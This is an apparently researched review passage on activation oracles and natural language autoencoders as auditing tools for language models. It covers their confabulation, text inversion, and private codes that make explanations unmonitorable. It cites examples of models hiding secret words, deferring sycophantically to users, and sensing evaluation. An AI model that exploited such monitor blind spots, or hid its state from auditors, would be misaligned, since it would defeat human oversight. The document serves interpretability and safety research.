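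An activation oracle extends this to a wider range of tasks. According to Anthropic's summary of the method, the oracle's prompt contains one placeholder for each activation and names the layer it came from. At an early layer of the oracle, the activation a is added to the vector x that already stands at the placeholder, after rescaling to the same length:

x′ = x + (‖x‖ / ‖a‖) a

The training data combines LatentQA's questions with yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment. The remaining task is to predict the words just before or after the token an activation came from, which needs no labels because the text supplies the answer. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) puts the total at about a million examples, of which about 600,000 involve predicting nearby words. Oracles are therefore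 trained heavily on recovering text.

### Four ways to be right

Anthropic gives an example of how an oracle could be right about a user but wrong about what the target model has concluded. The target may have noticed several things about a user without concluding from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess people's backgrounds could draw that conclusion itself. The table extends the example to four possible sources of the answer "Irish".

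| Source | How it could produce "Irish" | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The target's internal state | The target has concluded that the user is Irish | Change the state while keeping the words the same |
| The input text | The activation preserves the words "Cork" and "hurling", and the verbalizer draws the conclusion | Give a model the text and the question, without activations |
| The verbalizer's own knowledge | The activation conveys only a surname, which the verbalizer associates with Ireland | Use facts that only one of the two models has learned |
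| The wording of the question | The auditor asks "Is the user Irish?" and the verbalizer tends to answer yes | Reword the question, or ask it without activations |

Text inversion is answering from text recovered from the activation. The verbalizer usually needs some knowledge of its own too, in this case that people play hurling in Ireland. An auditor who already has the conversation learns nothing new about the target from such an answer, even though it is correct.

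The wording of a question can affect the answer even when the question seems neutral. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to find out whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. Language models can favor whichever option comes last, so the researchers asked the question with the two words in both orders and measured how strongly the oracle leaned toward "evaluation" each time. If the lean without any order effect is s and the last word gets an extra pull of b, the two measurements are s − b and s + b, which average to s. Averaging cancels the effect of order, but not any other bias toward the word "evaluation". Running the same questions without activations would reveal that bias.

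The text-only test also has a limitation. An activation depends only on the text and the target's weights, so a copy of the target that reads the same text will compute the same activations. If this copy does as well as the verbalizer, the question didn't require a verbalizer, but the verbalizer may still have read the target's activations. The test is therefore most informative when the text-only model lacks something the target has, such as knowledge from extra training.

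### A benchmark that needs no activations

Li and colleagues first applied the text-only test to a benchmark that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalizers work. Its questions are about simple facts related to something in the text, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in the first 20 tokens. The baseline was the same language model, given the original text instead of the activations.

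| Method | What it receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LatentQA | The activations of every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text-only baseline | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

These accuracies are averages over six kinds of fact. The trained verbalizer did no better than a model that was never given activations, so a high score on this benchmark can't show that a verbalizer reads anything beyond the text.

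The results varied by task. With Llama, LatentQA was significantly better than the baseline at naming athletes' sports (0.84 vs. 0.76) and positions (0.66 vs. 0.59), and significantly worse at matching foods to countries. The advantage on athletes might come from the target's internal state. But LatentQA had learned in training to answer briefly, while the baseline's answers sometimes ran past the 20-token limit, and this difference could explain a gap of that size.

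Li and colleagues then tested whether activations preserve enough of the text for inversion to work. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. They gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama model, which averaged 0.64 accuracy, the same as with the original text. LatentQA averaged 0.61 on the same layer. A verbalizer given the activations of every token could therefore get these scores by text inversion alone.

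The paper's claim that inversion always outperformed verbalization when both used a single layer is too strong, since LatentQA was ahead on both athlete tasks, by 0.10 and 0.07. The comparison with Patchscopes favors inversion more clearly. When Patchscopes was limited to one layer and one attempt per answer, its average accuracy fell to about 0.10, so most of its earlier score depended on having many attempts.

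An accurate verbalizer from a different model family would make a useful check, because it would have somewhat different knowledge. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations with LatentQA, but its accuracy was between 0.00 and 0.20 on every kind of fact, which is too low for it to serve as a check.

### Facts that only one model has learned

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented a set of people. Each had a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They trained the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but didn't train the verbalizer on them. They made three versions:

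- In the original version, a person's attributes are ones that people might associate with the name.
- The shuffled version assigns the attributes at random.
- The fantasy version uses made-up names and made-up attributes.

| Average accuracy over six attributes | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

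LatentQA's accuracy on country of origin fell from 0.72 to 0.03 when the attributes were shuffled so that they no longer fitted the names. The target had learned the shuffled facts in the same way as the original ones, so a verbalizer that read its knowledge should have done well on both. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on sports and board games, probably because those questions have few common answers and it had many attempts. When a verbalizer read the activations of a target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones. This is the strongest evidence that it was guessing from the name.

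The zeros for the fantasy version are weaker evidence than they look. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target had learned these facts, but a model can know something without representing it in the activations that researchers extract. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25. The attributes may have been barely present in those activations, in which case even a perfect verbalizer would have failed.

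The reverse experiment avoids this problem. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer, but not the target, on the fantasy people. The target's activations could not contain the attributes, so a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. LatentQA averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. When both models were trained on them, the averages were 0.24 and 0.35. Some of the correct answers are probably lucky guesses from a short list, and the two experiments may differ in other ways. Still, there is no sign that training the target on the fantasy people affected the answers.

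This is why Li and colleagues call the verbalizer "*too* expressive": it fills in facts that the target doesn't have. Of the three properties that make up expressiveness, their result concerns the knowledge a tool brings with it. They didn't vary the verbalizer's computing power or its freedom to write text. A verbalizer with the same size and freedom that had never learned about the fantasy people could not have named their favorite foods. The experiment therefore supports distrusting a verbalizer on topics it already has knowledge of, which is narrower than distrusting it for being expressive.

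Li and colleagues also tested only 8-billion-parameter models, using Patchscopes and LatentQA. Activation oracles have much more varied training, so they might have learned to rely more on the activations.

### The same words in different states

Jakkli and colleagues tested the released activation oracles on questions an auditor might ask, mostly with Qwen 3 32B as the target. The most common problem was vague answers, which are rarely wrong but give an auditor nothing to check. On 77 questions about 33 pieces of written reasoning, a judge model rated 49.4% of the answers vague or generic.

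The oracle often invented its more specific answers. In one problem about arranging plates in a circle, it correctly mentioned arrangements but described the letters of the word BANANA. When Jakkli and colleagues asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target had written it, the oracle kept giving 10 and 12, even when the true answer was 138 or −8369. The right number may have been further down the oracle's list of candidates, but they didn't check.

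Their cleanest test for text inversion used pairs of problems. In one version, a swimming pool is 25 m long and 10 m wide. The other gives its floor area, 250 m², but not its dimensions. The target's reasoning on both versions contained some identical phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that give no clue whether information is missing. The activations over these phrases still differ because they depend on all the preceding text. An oracle that relied on this difference should give different answers for the two versions, but the tested oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported missing information in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing, and it never identified what was missing in the others.

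This is good evidence that the oracle was responding mainly to the words. The evidence would be stronger if a probe had shown that the target's activations distinguish complete problems from incomplete ones. Those activations may not represent the gap, in which case the oracle was right not to report one.

Another test used cases where the target changed its answer to a question about a social situation to agree with the user. The target then defended the new answer in its written reasoning without mentioning the user's opinion. The oracle, given the whole reply, separated these cases from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but it was tested on its training examples, so that figure is too high.

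In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) dispute this result. They found that oracles built on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question, so they look useless if researchers count only right and wrong answers. On a similar test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83, because it leaned less strongly toward "No" when the target was deferring to the user. The same threshold problem affected lie detectors. But that problem doesn't fully explain the earlier result, since 0.60 was already an AUROC. The 0.60 estimate came from 20 prompts, so chance may account for much of the difference.

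The tests on censored topics show why a no-activation baseline is needed. Chinese models such as Qwen have often learned facts about Tiananmen Square or the persecution of Falun Gong that they refuse to discuss, so an oracle might be able to extract them. The oracle did give some of these facts, but it is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen and has learned the same ones. Jakkli and colleagues found that the oracle revealed the censored information more readily without activations than with them. They suspect that training it to answer all kinds of questions had weakened its censorship. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript did about as well as the oracle on most prompts.

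An auditor who ran only the normal version could easily have reported that the target was hiding its knowledge of Tiananmen Square. The report would have been correct, but the oracle's answer would not have been evidence for it. The conference version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends the no-activation baseline as a standard check, and also recommends tasks that text inversion can't solve.

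### Where oracles beat the text

Oracles did better when Jakkli and colleagues asked them why a model was about to change direction partway through its reasoning. The oracle received only the activations around the turning point, which was often the word "Wait". About 10% of its answers were both correct and specific, or about 5% after excluding those that would have been easy to guess from the preceding text.

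The oracle still did better than the text-only baselines in this test. On 181 cases, a language model that saw only the words at the turning point got none right, and one that also saw the user's prompt got 51. To find out what the oracle was using, Jakkli and colleagues edited the earlier reasoning. In one example, the model had checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and they rewrote the passage to check the last digit instead, leaving the words at the turning point unchanged. The oracle correctly switched from algebra to digits, but the phrase "units digit" came immediately before the turning point. In 15 edited examples, every correct change repeated a keyword from just before the turning point. An activation carries information forward from earlier words, so the oracle could have recovered the keyword without reading any more of the target's reasoning.

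Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle's explanations averaged 1.26 on a five-point scale when it read only the last activation and 2.10 when it read the last 50. With about 20 activations it matched a model that had the full text, and with 50 it scored higher. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have occurred because the oracle was given too few activations. The choice of layer can matter even more. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026), one oracle's accuracy was 6% with activations from a layer halfway through the target model and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through.

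Jakkli and colleagues also found an advantage when the oracle had to choose between four possible reasons for a change of direction. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that saw only the same few words, but there were 15 questions, so the difference was three answers. The oracle was also better at predicting the next and previous words, as expected, since it had trained on this task.

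The clearest success involved steering, where researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change its behavior. Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" direction at a range of strengths and asked the oracle whether the model was behaving strangely. At a strength of 0.15, the oracle detected the change, even though the target's text was almost the same as before and a language model that read it detected nothing. Text inversion can't explain this, since the text contained no sign of a pirate. But the researchers had put the signal directly into the activations, and a belief that a model forms for itself may be much harder to read.

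### Secrets that are absent from the text

Anthropic's summary reports more natural evidence that oracles can read a model's internal state. It comes from Taboo, a game in which a model gives clues to a secret word without ever writing it. Researchers fine-tuned a target model not to reveal a particular word, even when asked directly. They extracted the activation just before the target started its reply and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?"

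This setup excludes most of the other explanations. The text doesn't contain the word, and the question doesn't suggest one. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, which had not yet been given a secret, so it couldn't have learned which word to name. If the activations came from a reply that contained clues, the oracle could still infer the word from them, but there are no clues before the reply begins.

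Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks, including this one. The exception was a task where ordinary prompting could get the target to reveal its secret. In another of the tasks, the target had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, and the oracle had to identify what the fine-tuning was about. It received the difference between two activations from the same prompt:

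δ = h_fine-tuned − h_original

Both models read the same words, so subtracting one activation from the other removes much of what the activations share. The difference contains less information that text inversion could use to recover the input, and it makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to see.

Differences between the tasks probably explain why oracles could find a Taboo model's secret word while Li and colleagues' verbalizers could not report what a target had learned from fine-tuning. A Taboo model has learned a single secret that is relevant to nearly every reply, and it is an ordinary word that the oracle had already encountered. Li and colleagues' targets learned many facts about many people, and a given fact may not have been active when they extracted the activations. In the fantasy version, the verbalizer would also have needed to produce a name it had never encountered. Oracles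 can therefore read at least some of a model's internal state, but their success at finding a persistent secret word is a poor guide to how well they read information that is only briefly active.

Even on Taboo, an auditor who relied on a single answer would be wrong more than half the time. Bauer and colleagues measured an accuracy of 46.6% for single answers, which is still impressive for a task with thousands of possible words. Sampling ten answers per case and keeping only the cases where they strongly agreed raised precision to 94.3% but discarded about four fifths of the cases.

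### Better training and larger models

Jakkli and colleagues attributed the failures to how current oracles are trained and suggested using the target's own reasoning as training data. Bauer and colleagues, whose group overlaps with theirs, tried this along with several other changes. The most effective change was to replace LatentQA's questions with ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which split a piece of the target's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Bauer and colleagues also used the target's own writing for the word-prediction task, gave the oracle activations from five neighboring layers at once and doubled the strength of the inserted activations.

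Bauer and colleagues scored the results on AObench, a set of tests they designed to resist text inversion. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the original recipe scored 0.244. The new questions alone raised this to 0.310, and all the changes together to 0.435. Hallucinations at first became more common, which they attribute to the oracle making more specific claims. The rest of the changes then raised the hallucination score, where higher is better, from 68.8% to 84.6%. Specificity improved from 0.076 to 0.205, so the answers are still often vague. The new oracle also did considerably better on a test that, like the swimming pool problems, presents the same words after different contexts.

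The new oracle can compute and write at least as much as the old one, and it reads more of the target, yet it makes fewer unsupported claims. Some of the errors that an auditor might have blamed on the method's expressiveness came from the training data.

The new questions don't remove every alternative explanation. The correct answer to each one is what the target went on to write, so an oracle that started as a copy of the target could recover the first part of the reasoning and continue it, much as an oracle could work out that a user is Irish. Bauer and colleagues briefly tried giving a model the same training with the text but without the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, although they consider the run too uncertain to be strong evidence. When they trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. An attempt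 to directly reward oracles for several things, including changing their answers when the activations changed, improved some scores and lowered others.

Bauer and colleagues describe oracles as a marginal improvement in capability and a substantial one in ease of use. They recommend oracles for complex, open-ended questions, and note that in many settings a person could reach the same insight by reading the target's written reasoning.

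Scale may also improve oracles. Anthropic reports in its summary that oracles for four models got better with more training data and more varied tasks. In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce published *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*, which applies the method to target models about thirty times the size of the one Jakkli and colleagues used. Larger models may have richer internal states to read, and larger oracles may read them better. But a larger oracle also has more knowledge to guess with, and a larger text-only baseline is harder to beat. An auditor would need the same controls before attributing a higher score at that scale to the activations.

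### Learning not to report a concept

An auditor who suspects a particular model might try to improve an oracle by training it on that model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make the oracle worse at recovering the information the auditor wants. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). They then trained an oracle on each copy, using the same questions and procedure, and tested which words the oracles could recover.

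| Oracle's training activations came from | Exact word recovered | Word or a close associate recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for targets that give helpful clues and were fine-tuned only on Taboo data. Every oracle did worse on targets that had learned to refuse, and the differences between oracles were smaller on those targets.

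The oracle's blind spot depends on what it was trained on. Bersia and Gaintseva also made targets with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". Oracles trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on a "moon" model did the opposite. Both words were present in the same activations, so neither the target nor a general loss of skill can explain the pattern.

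The missing word was still somewhere inside the oracle. A linear probe on the oracle's own activations could identify the secret far more often than chance, even though the oracle didn't write it. Bersia and Gaintseva tracked the problem through the oracle's layers by projecting each layer's activation onto the vocabulary and finding where the secret word ranked among all possible next words:

Δ = log₁₀(rank in the fine-tuned oracle / rank in the original oracle)

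A value of 1 means the word ranks ten times lower in the fine-tuned oracle. The gap was small in early layers and grew sharply in later ones. Undoing the fine-tuning in layers 18–23 restored the word's probability the most, which suggests that training had changed how the oracle turns its internal representation into an answer.

Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the exact mechanism. One plausible explanation is that the secret left a trace in nearly all the training activations but was rarely the right answer to a training question, so an oracle could reduce its errors by learning to ignore that trace. The study covers five words and one small model, and an oracle trained to answer different questions might not develop the same blind spot.

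These oracles all have the same architecture and size, and all can write any word, but their success rate at recovering the secret ranged from 35% to 94%, depending on which model's activations they had trained on. An auditor can't tell from an oracle's answers that it has missed the secret, because the oracles were often confident when they named a wrong word. Comparing the answers with those of an oracle trained on the original model would help, if the developer has kept a copy from before the model learned the secret. A linear probe could also check the answers, but only if the auditor already had a word in mind.

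## Does rebuilding the activation show that an explanation is true?

An activation oracle gives an auditor an answer but nothing to check it against. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) seems to solve this problem, because each explanation comes with a score for how well a second model can rebuild the activation from the text alone. A high score means the text must contain a good deal of information about the activation. The text can still be false, though, and several studies from 2026 suggest that it often is.

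### How an NLA learns to write explanations

In the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation h came from, which is typically about two thirds of the way through the model. It reads the verbalizer's text and converts its own activation at the final token into ĥ, an estimate of h.

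An untrained copy produces nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began training with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each one, and paired the summary with the target's activation at the cut. The verbalizer learned to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. They told Opus to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point, so the verbalizer was first trained on another model's guesses. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

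After the warm start there are no more summaries. The two models train together to minimize

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations that lead to a smaller reconstruction error more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

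The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation. If guessing the mean every time gave an average error of 0.50 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70. The warm start typically reaches an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

The score looks like a built-in check on a very expressive tool. A verbalizer can write anything, but if it ignored the activation and made up a plausible story, its text would not help the reconstructor rebuild the activation. The score also needs no labels, so it can be computed even for states that nobody has thought to ask about. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. The paper adds the caveat that nothing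 in the loss requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

Training on this score makes the explanations more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers, and results on all five improved as the FVE rose, although one classification test improved only from 83% to 86%.

### False claims in an NLA for Claude

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and check them against the text. The explanation for a passage about Korean historical records got the subject right but cited a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

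*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that the passage supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about a named person or thing, and 24% of claims about finer details. False claims were usually related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but relevant claim hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though these results suggest that training should gradually replace false claims with true ones. The differences between true and false claims were also noisy, so the reconstructor is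 only a weak check on any single claim.

These results may not carry over to claims about the model's thinking. The warm-start summaries were based on the text, which Opus could see, but it could only guess at the target's thoughts.

### A high score from false summaries

Zhang and Turner tested how much the score depends on truth by training an NLA on deliberate falsehoods. They repeated the recipe for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but told Claude to make every statement in the warm-start summaries false. For example, the summary of an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art placed the craft's origins in Portuguese fishing villages.

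After full training, this NLA had an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from ordinary summaries. A judge model rated only 0.7% of this NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA. Training had also lowered the ordinary NLA's share of plausible claims, from 21% just after the warm start.

In another experiment, the researchers ended every summary with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps. A sentence that is the same in every explanation gives the reconstructor no information and uses up part of the 150-token limit. But a false statement that varies with the input can help the reconstructor. If the verbalizer mentioned Portuguese fishing villages whenever the text was about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor could learn the association. Training on reconstruction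 therefore removes uninformative text, but not necessarily false text.

A few true words may also account for much of the score. Even the false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. *Some observations about NLA explanations*, an online post about a released NLA for the model Gemma, describes three-paragraph explanations whose last paragraph is about the final token. Removing that paragraph increased the error much more than removing the other two together. Zhang and Turner then trained an NLA using only the last paragraph of each summary, which reached an FVE of 0.67. A high score may therefore mostly reflect that the verbalizer named the current word, which an auditor can already see in the transcript.

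These experiments used small models, and Zhang and Turner trained on a fifth as many documents as the released recipe uses. Anthropic's NLAs for Claude produce longer explanations with a higher share of true claims. But the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE (0.61) than the ordinary Qwen NLA, so ranking the two by reconstruction would put the Qwen NLA first, even though a smaller share of its claims are true.

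### True statements that earn no reward

Lek and colleagues examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet the explanations were informative enough that a judge that saw nothing else could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

They also trained their own NLAs on three open models. As the FVE rose during training, so did an index that combines the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing defects, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. This evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest, because part of the index measures bad prose, and any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be correlated. But measures of unsupported content alone also rose, by up to 11 percentage points.

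Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to what the loss can reward, and illustrate it with a toy example in two dimensions. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to be any of four directions: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The reconstructor's guess u must also have length 1, so its error is

‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2(h·u)

Without an explanation, h·u averages zero for any guess, and the expected error is 2. Suppose the verbalizer writes "horizontal", which is true and rules out half of the possibilities. The two that remain point in opposite directions, so h·u still averages zero, the expected error is still 2, and the verbalizer gets no reward for the explanation.

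If it had written "right or up", it would also have ruled out half of the possibilities. In this case, the best guess lies halfway between the two directions, and the error falls to 2 − √2, or about 0.59. In general, the lowest possible error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Information that leaves this average unchanged is worth nothing to an NLA, however much it would help a human reader.

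Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and asks it to remove the noise:

x = a·h + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here ε is random noise, and a and b set the amounts of signal and noise in the copy. Suppose the true direction points right and the noisy copy, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5), which is about equally close to right and up. An explanation of "horizontal" rules out up, so the reconstructor can make a much better guess. The verbalizer's reward adds up this benefit over many noise levels. With an ideal reconstructor, the reward for "horizontal" is about log 2, the information gained by halving the number of possibilities.

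| Target model | Unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Writing defects per explanation, ordinary NLA | Writing defects per explanation, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA scored within about four points of the ordinary NLA on the tests of usefulness. The two verbalizers are the same size and both write free text, so this is good evidence that the confabulation rate depends on more than expressiveness. However, most of Flow-NLA's claims are still unsupported.

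The four directions also show only why a true statement can go unrewarded, not why the verbalizer adds false ones. The new reward has no term for truth either. Lek and colleagues say that it may still reward unsupported wording, and that other differences between their runs limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the new reward. Training against the source text would target false claims directly, but they warn that it could push the verbalizer away from describing what the activation contains.

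### Changing one claim at a time

Even if most claims are false, the score could still be useful if it dropped whenever a particular claim was wrong. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each specific claim, another language model rewrote the explanation so that only that claim changed, and the reconstructor processed the new version. The score r was 0 for a reconstruction no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a threshold, such as

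r(original explanation) − r(explanation with one claim changed) > 0.05

The original explanations scored well, with an average r of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims were grounded. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10.

The result depends heavily on the quality of the edits. Dingeto tried two models as editors, and one often rewrote surrounding material too, which inflated apparent grounding about sevenfold. The final audit used an editor whose changes were valid 99.3% of the time.

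The 2% figure is a lower bound because reconstruction is not very sensitive to individual claims. In a control experiment, Dingeto used the score to identify a topic that the activation was known to encode, and got the right one only 28% of the time. The test must therefore have missed some claims that did reflect the activation.

A second experiment clarifies what the score measures. Paraphrasing an explanation lowered r from 0.84 to 0.75, shuffling its words lowered it to 0.32, and hiding its content words lowered it to 0.04. The reconstructor relied on the general meaning of the text, which a wrong name or date hardly affected.

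Many of the details may never have been in the activation. After correcting for chance, linear probes recovered specific facts with only about 6% accuracy, compared with 18% for the general subject. If the verbalizer had left such details out, the reconstruction score would hardly have changed.

### When false words become a code

A claim can be grounded without being true. Dingeto showed this with small models trained on stories generated from a template, so the correct content was always known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's explanation, which had a score of 0.94, placed her at a market with a mirror and added that she goes on to paint and finds a shell.

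| Word in the explanation | True? | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| Market | No | 0.10 |
| Mirror | No | 0.11 |
| Paint | No | 0.14 |
| Shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the true one. The verbalizer and reconstructor had trained together, so "market" could have become a signal for some pattern in the activation unrelated to markets. "Paint" is the clearest case, because the story mentions Mia's activity only after the point where Dingeto took the activation, so the activation couldn't have contained it.

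Dingeto calls such wording a private code. It developed in all five runs of the standard training. To check that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never been trained on the verbalizer's output. If "market" had carried its ordinary meaning, the new reconstructor should have relied on it too. But the share of grounded claims in the coded parts fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims remained grounded, so the drop wasn't just due to the new reconstructor being worse overall.

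The evidence from full-sized NLAs is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden messages by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which rules out a code that depends on exact wording but not one like Mia's, because the French translation would still mention a market.

Swapping the reconstructor is a better test for this kind of code. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran this test on two of the released NLAs and found signs of a private convention in the Gemma-3-12B NLA but not in the Qwen2.5-7B one.

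Denamganaï also proves that reconstruction can't rule out such codes. Suppose a verbalizer swapped the words "forest" and "market" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but the text would mislead a human reader, so even a perfect score can't show that the words have their ordinary meanings. Only the warm start and the penalty on changes of style keep an NLA's text close to plain English.

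Using the score to catch deliberate lies would be especially risky. Dingeto tested this on a version of Pythia-160M, a very small language model, by changing true words in explanations to false ones. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173, but the least damaging false word lowered it by only 0.022. A linear probe on the activation still separated the true words from these false ones with an AUROC of 0.952, but only because Dingeto had trained this version of Pythia to keep certain words easy for a linear probe to read. On an ordinarily trained version, the probe did no better than chance (0.508), and the special training didn't help with words it hadn't covered.

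### Why the error rates differ

The studies report very different numbers, but they measured different things.

| Study | NLA | What the number measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claims that the text supports | 64% for themes, 28% for entities, 24% for details |
| Lek and colleagues | Four released NLAs for open models | Claims that the text contradicts or does not support | 76–93% |
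| Zhang and Turner | Their own, for Qwen2.5-7B | Plausibility of claims, with partial credit | 7.6% |
| Dingeto | Released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B | Specific claims that the reconstruction depends on | About 2% |

Dingeto's 2% is not the share of claims that are true, so it doesn't mean that 98% of them are false. "Mia" was true but not grounded, and "market" was grounded but not true.

The other three are easier to reconcile. Lek and colleagues found 92.6% of claims unsupported in the released Qwen NLA, which leaves 7.4% supported, close to Zhang and Turner's 7.6%. The match is partly luck, because 16.3% of claims were supported in Lek and colleagues' own Qwen NLA, and the two studies used different judges. Dingeto used a third judge and reports that 74.7% of claims in a random sample were false, so the choice of judge and the definition of a claim could easily shift the result by 10 or 20 points.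 Lek and colleagues count a claim as an error if the text doesn't address it, even if the claim is true, and they exclude predictions about what comes next and claims about hidden computation.

The target model seems to matter too. With the same judge, the share of unsupported claims was 92.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but about 76% for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The NLA for Opus 4.6, which is presumably a much larger model, does better still, at least on themes, but the texts and the judge were different.

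The studies also disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. Confabulation got worse in the open models trained by Lek and colleagues and by Zhang and Turner, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw little change in the Claude models. Model size or the reinforcement learning algorithm may explain the difference. *Some observations about NLA explanations* notes that Anthropic used a different, unpublished algorithm for Claude.

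### Identifying a state without explaining it

All these error rates are for claims about the input. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction is even weaker evidence for claims about what the model is doing.

They give the example of an explanation with two parts: a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only those two words to find the right region of activation space. If someone replaced the second part with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the falsehood itself would not lower the score, which would change only as far as the new wording moved the rebuilt activation.

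Reconstruction therefore tests sufficiency, meaning whether the text contains enough information to pick out the activation. To test what an activation does, researchers have to intervene on it. Šekrst and Geld give an example from earlier research on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas and answered "Austin". Researchers replaced that feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the label "Texas" had been wrong, the replacement would probably not have produced that answer.

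Šekrst and Geld apply the same reasoning to the NLA's reports of test awareness. In the experiments on realism and steering, those reports changed as predicted, so they probably track something real. But a state that represented only how artificial a prompt looked would respond the same way, much as a linear probe can respond to a prompt's layout.

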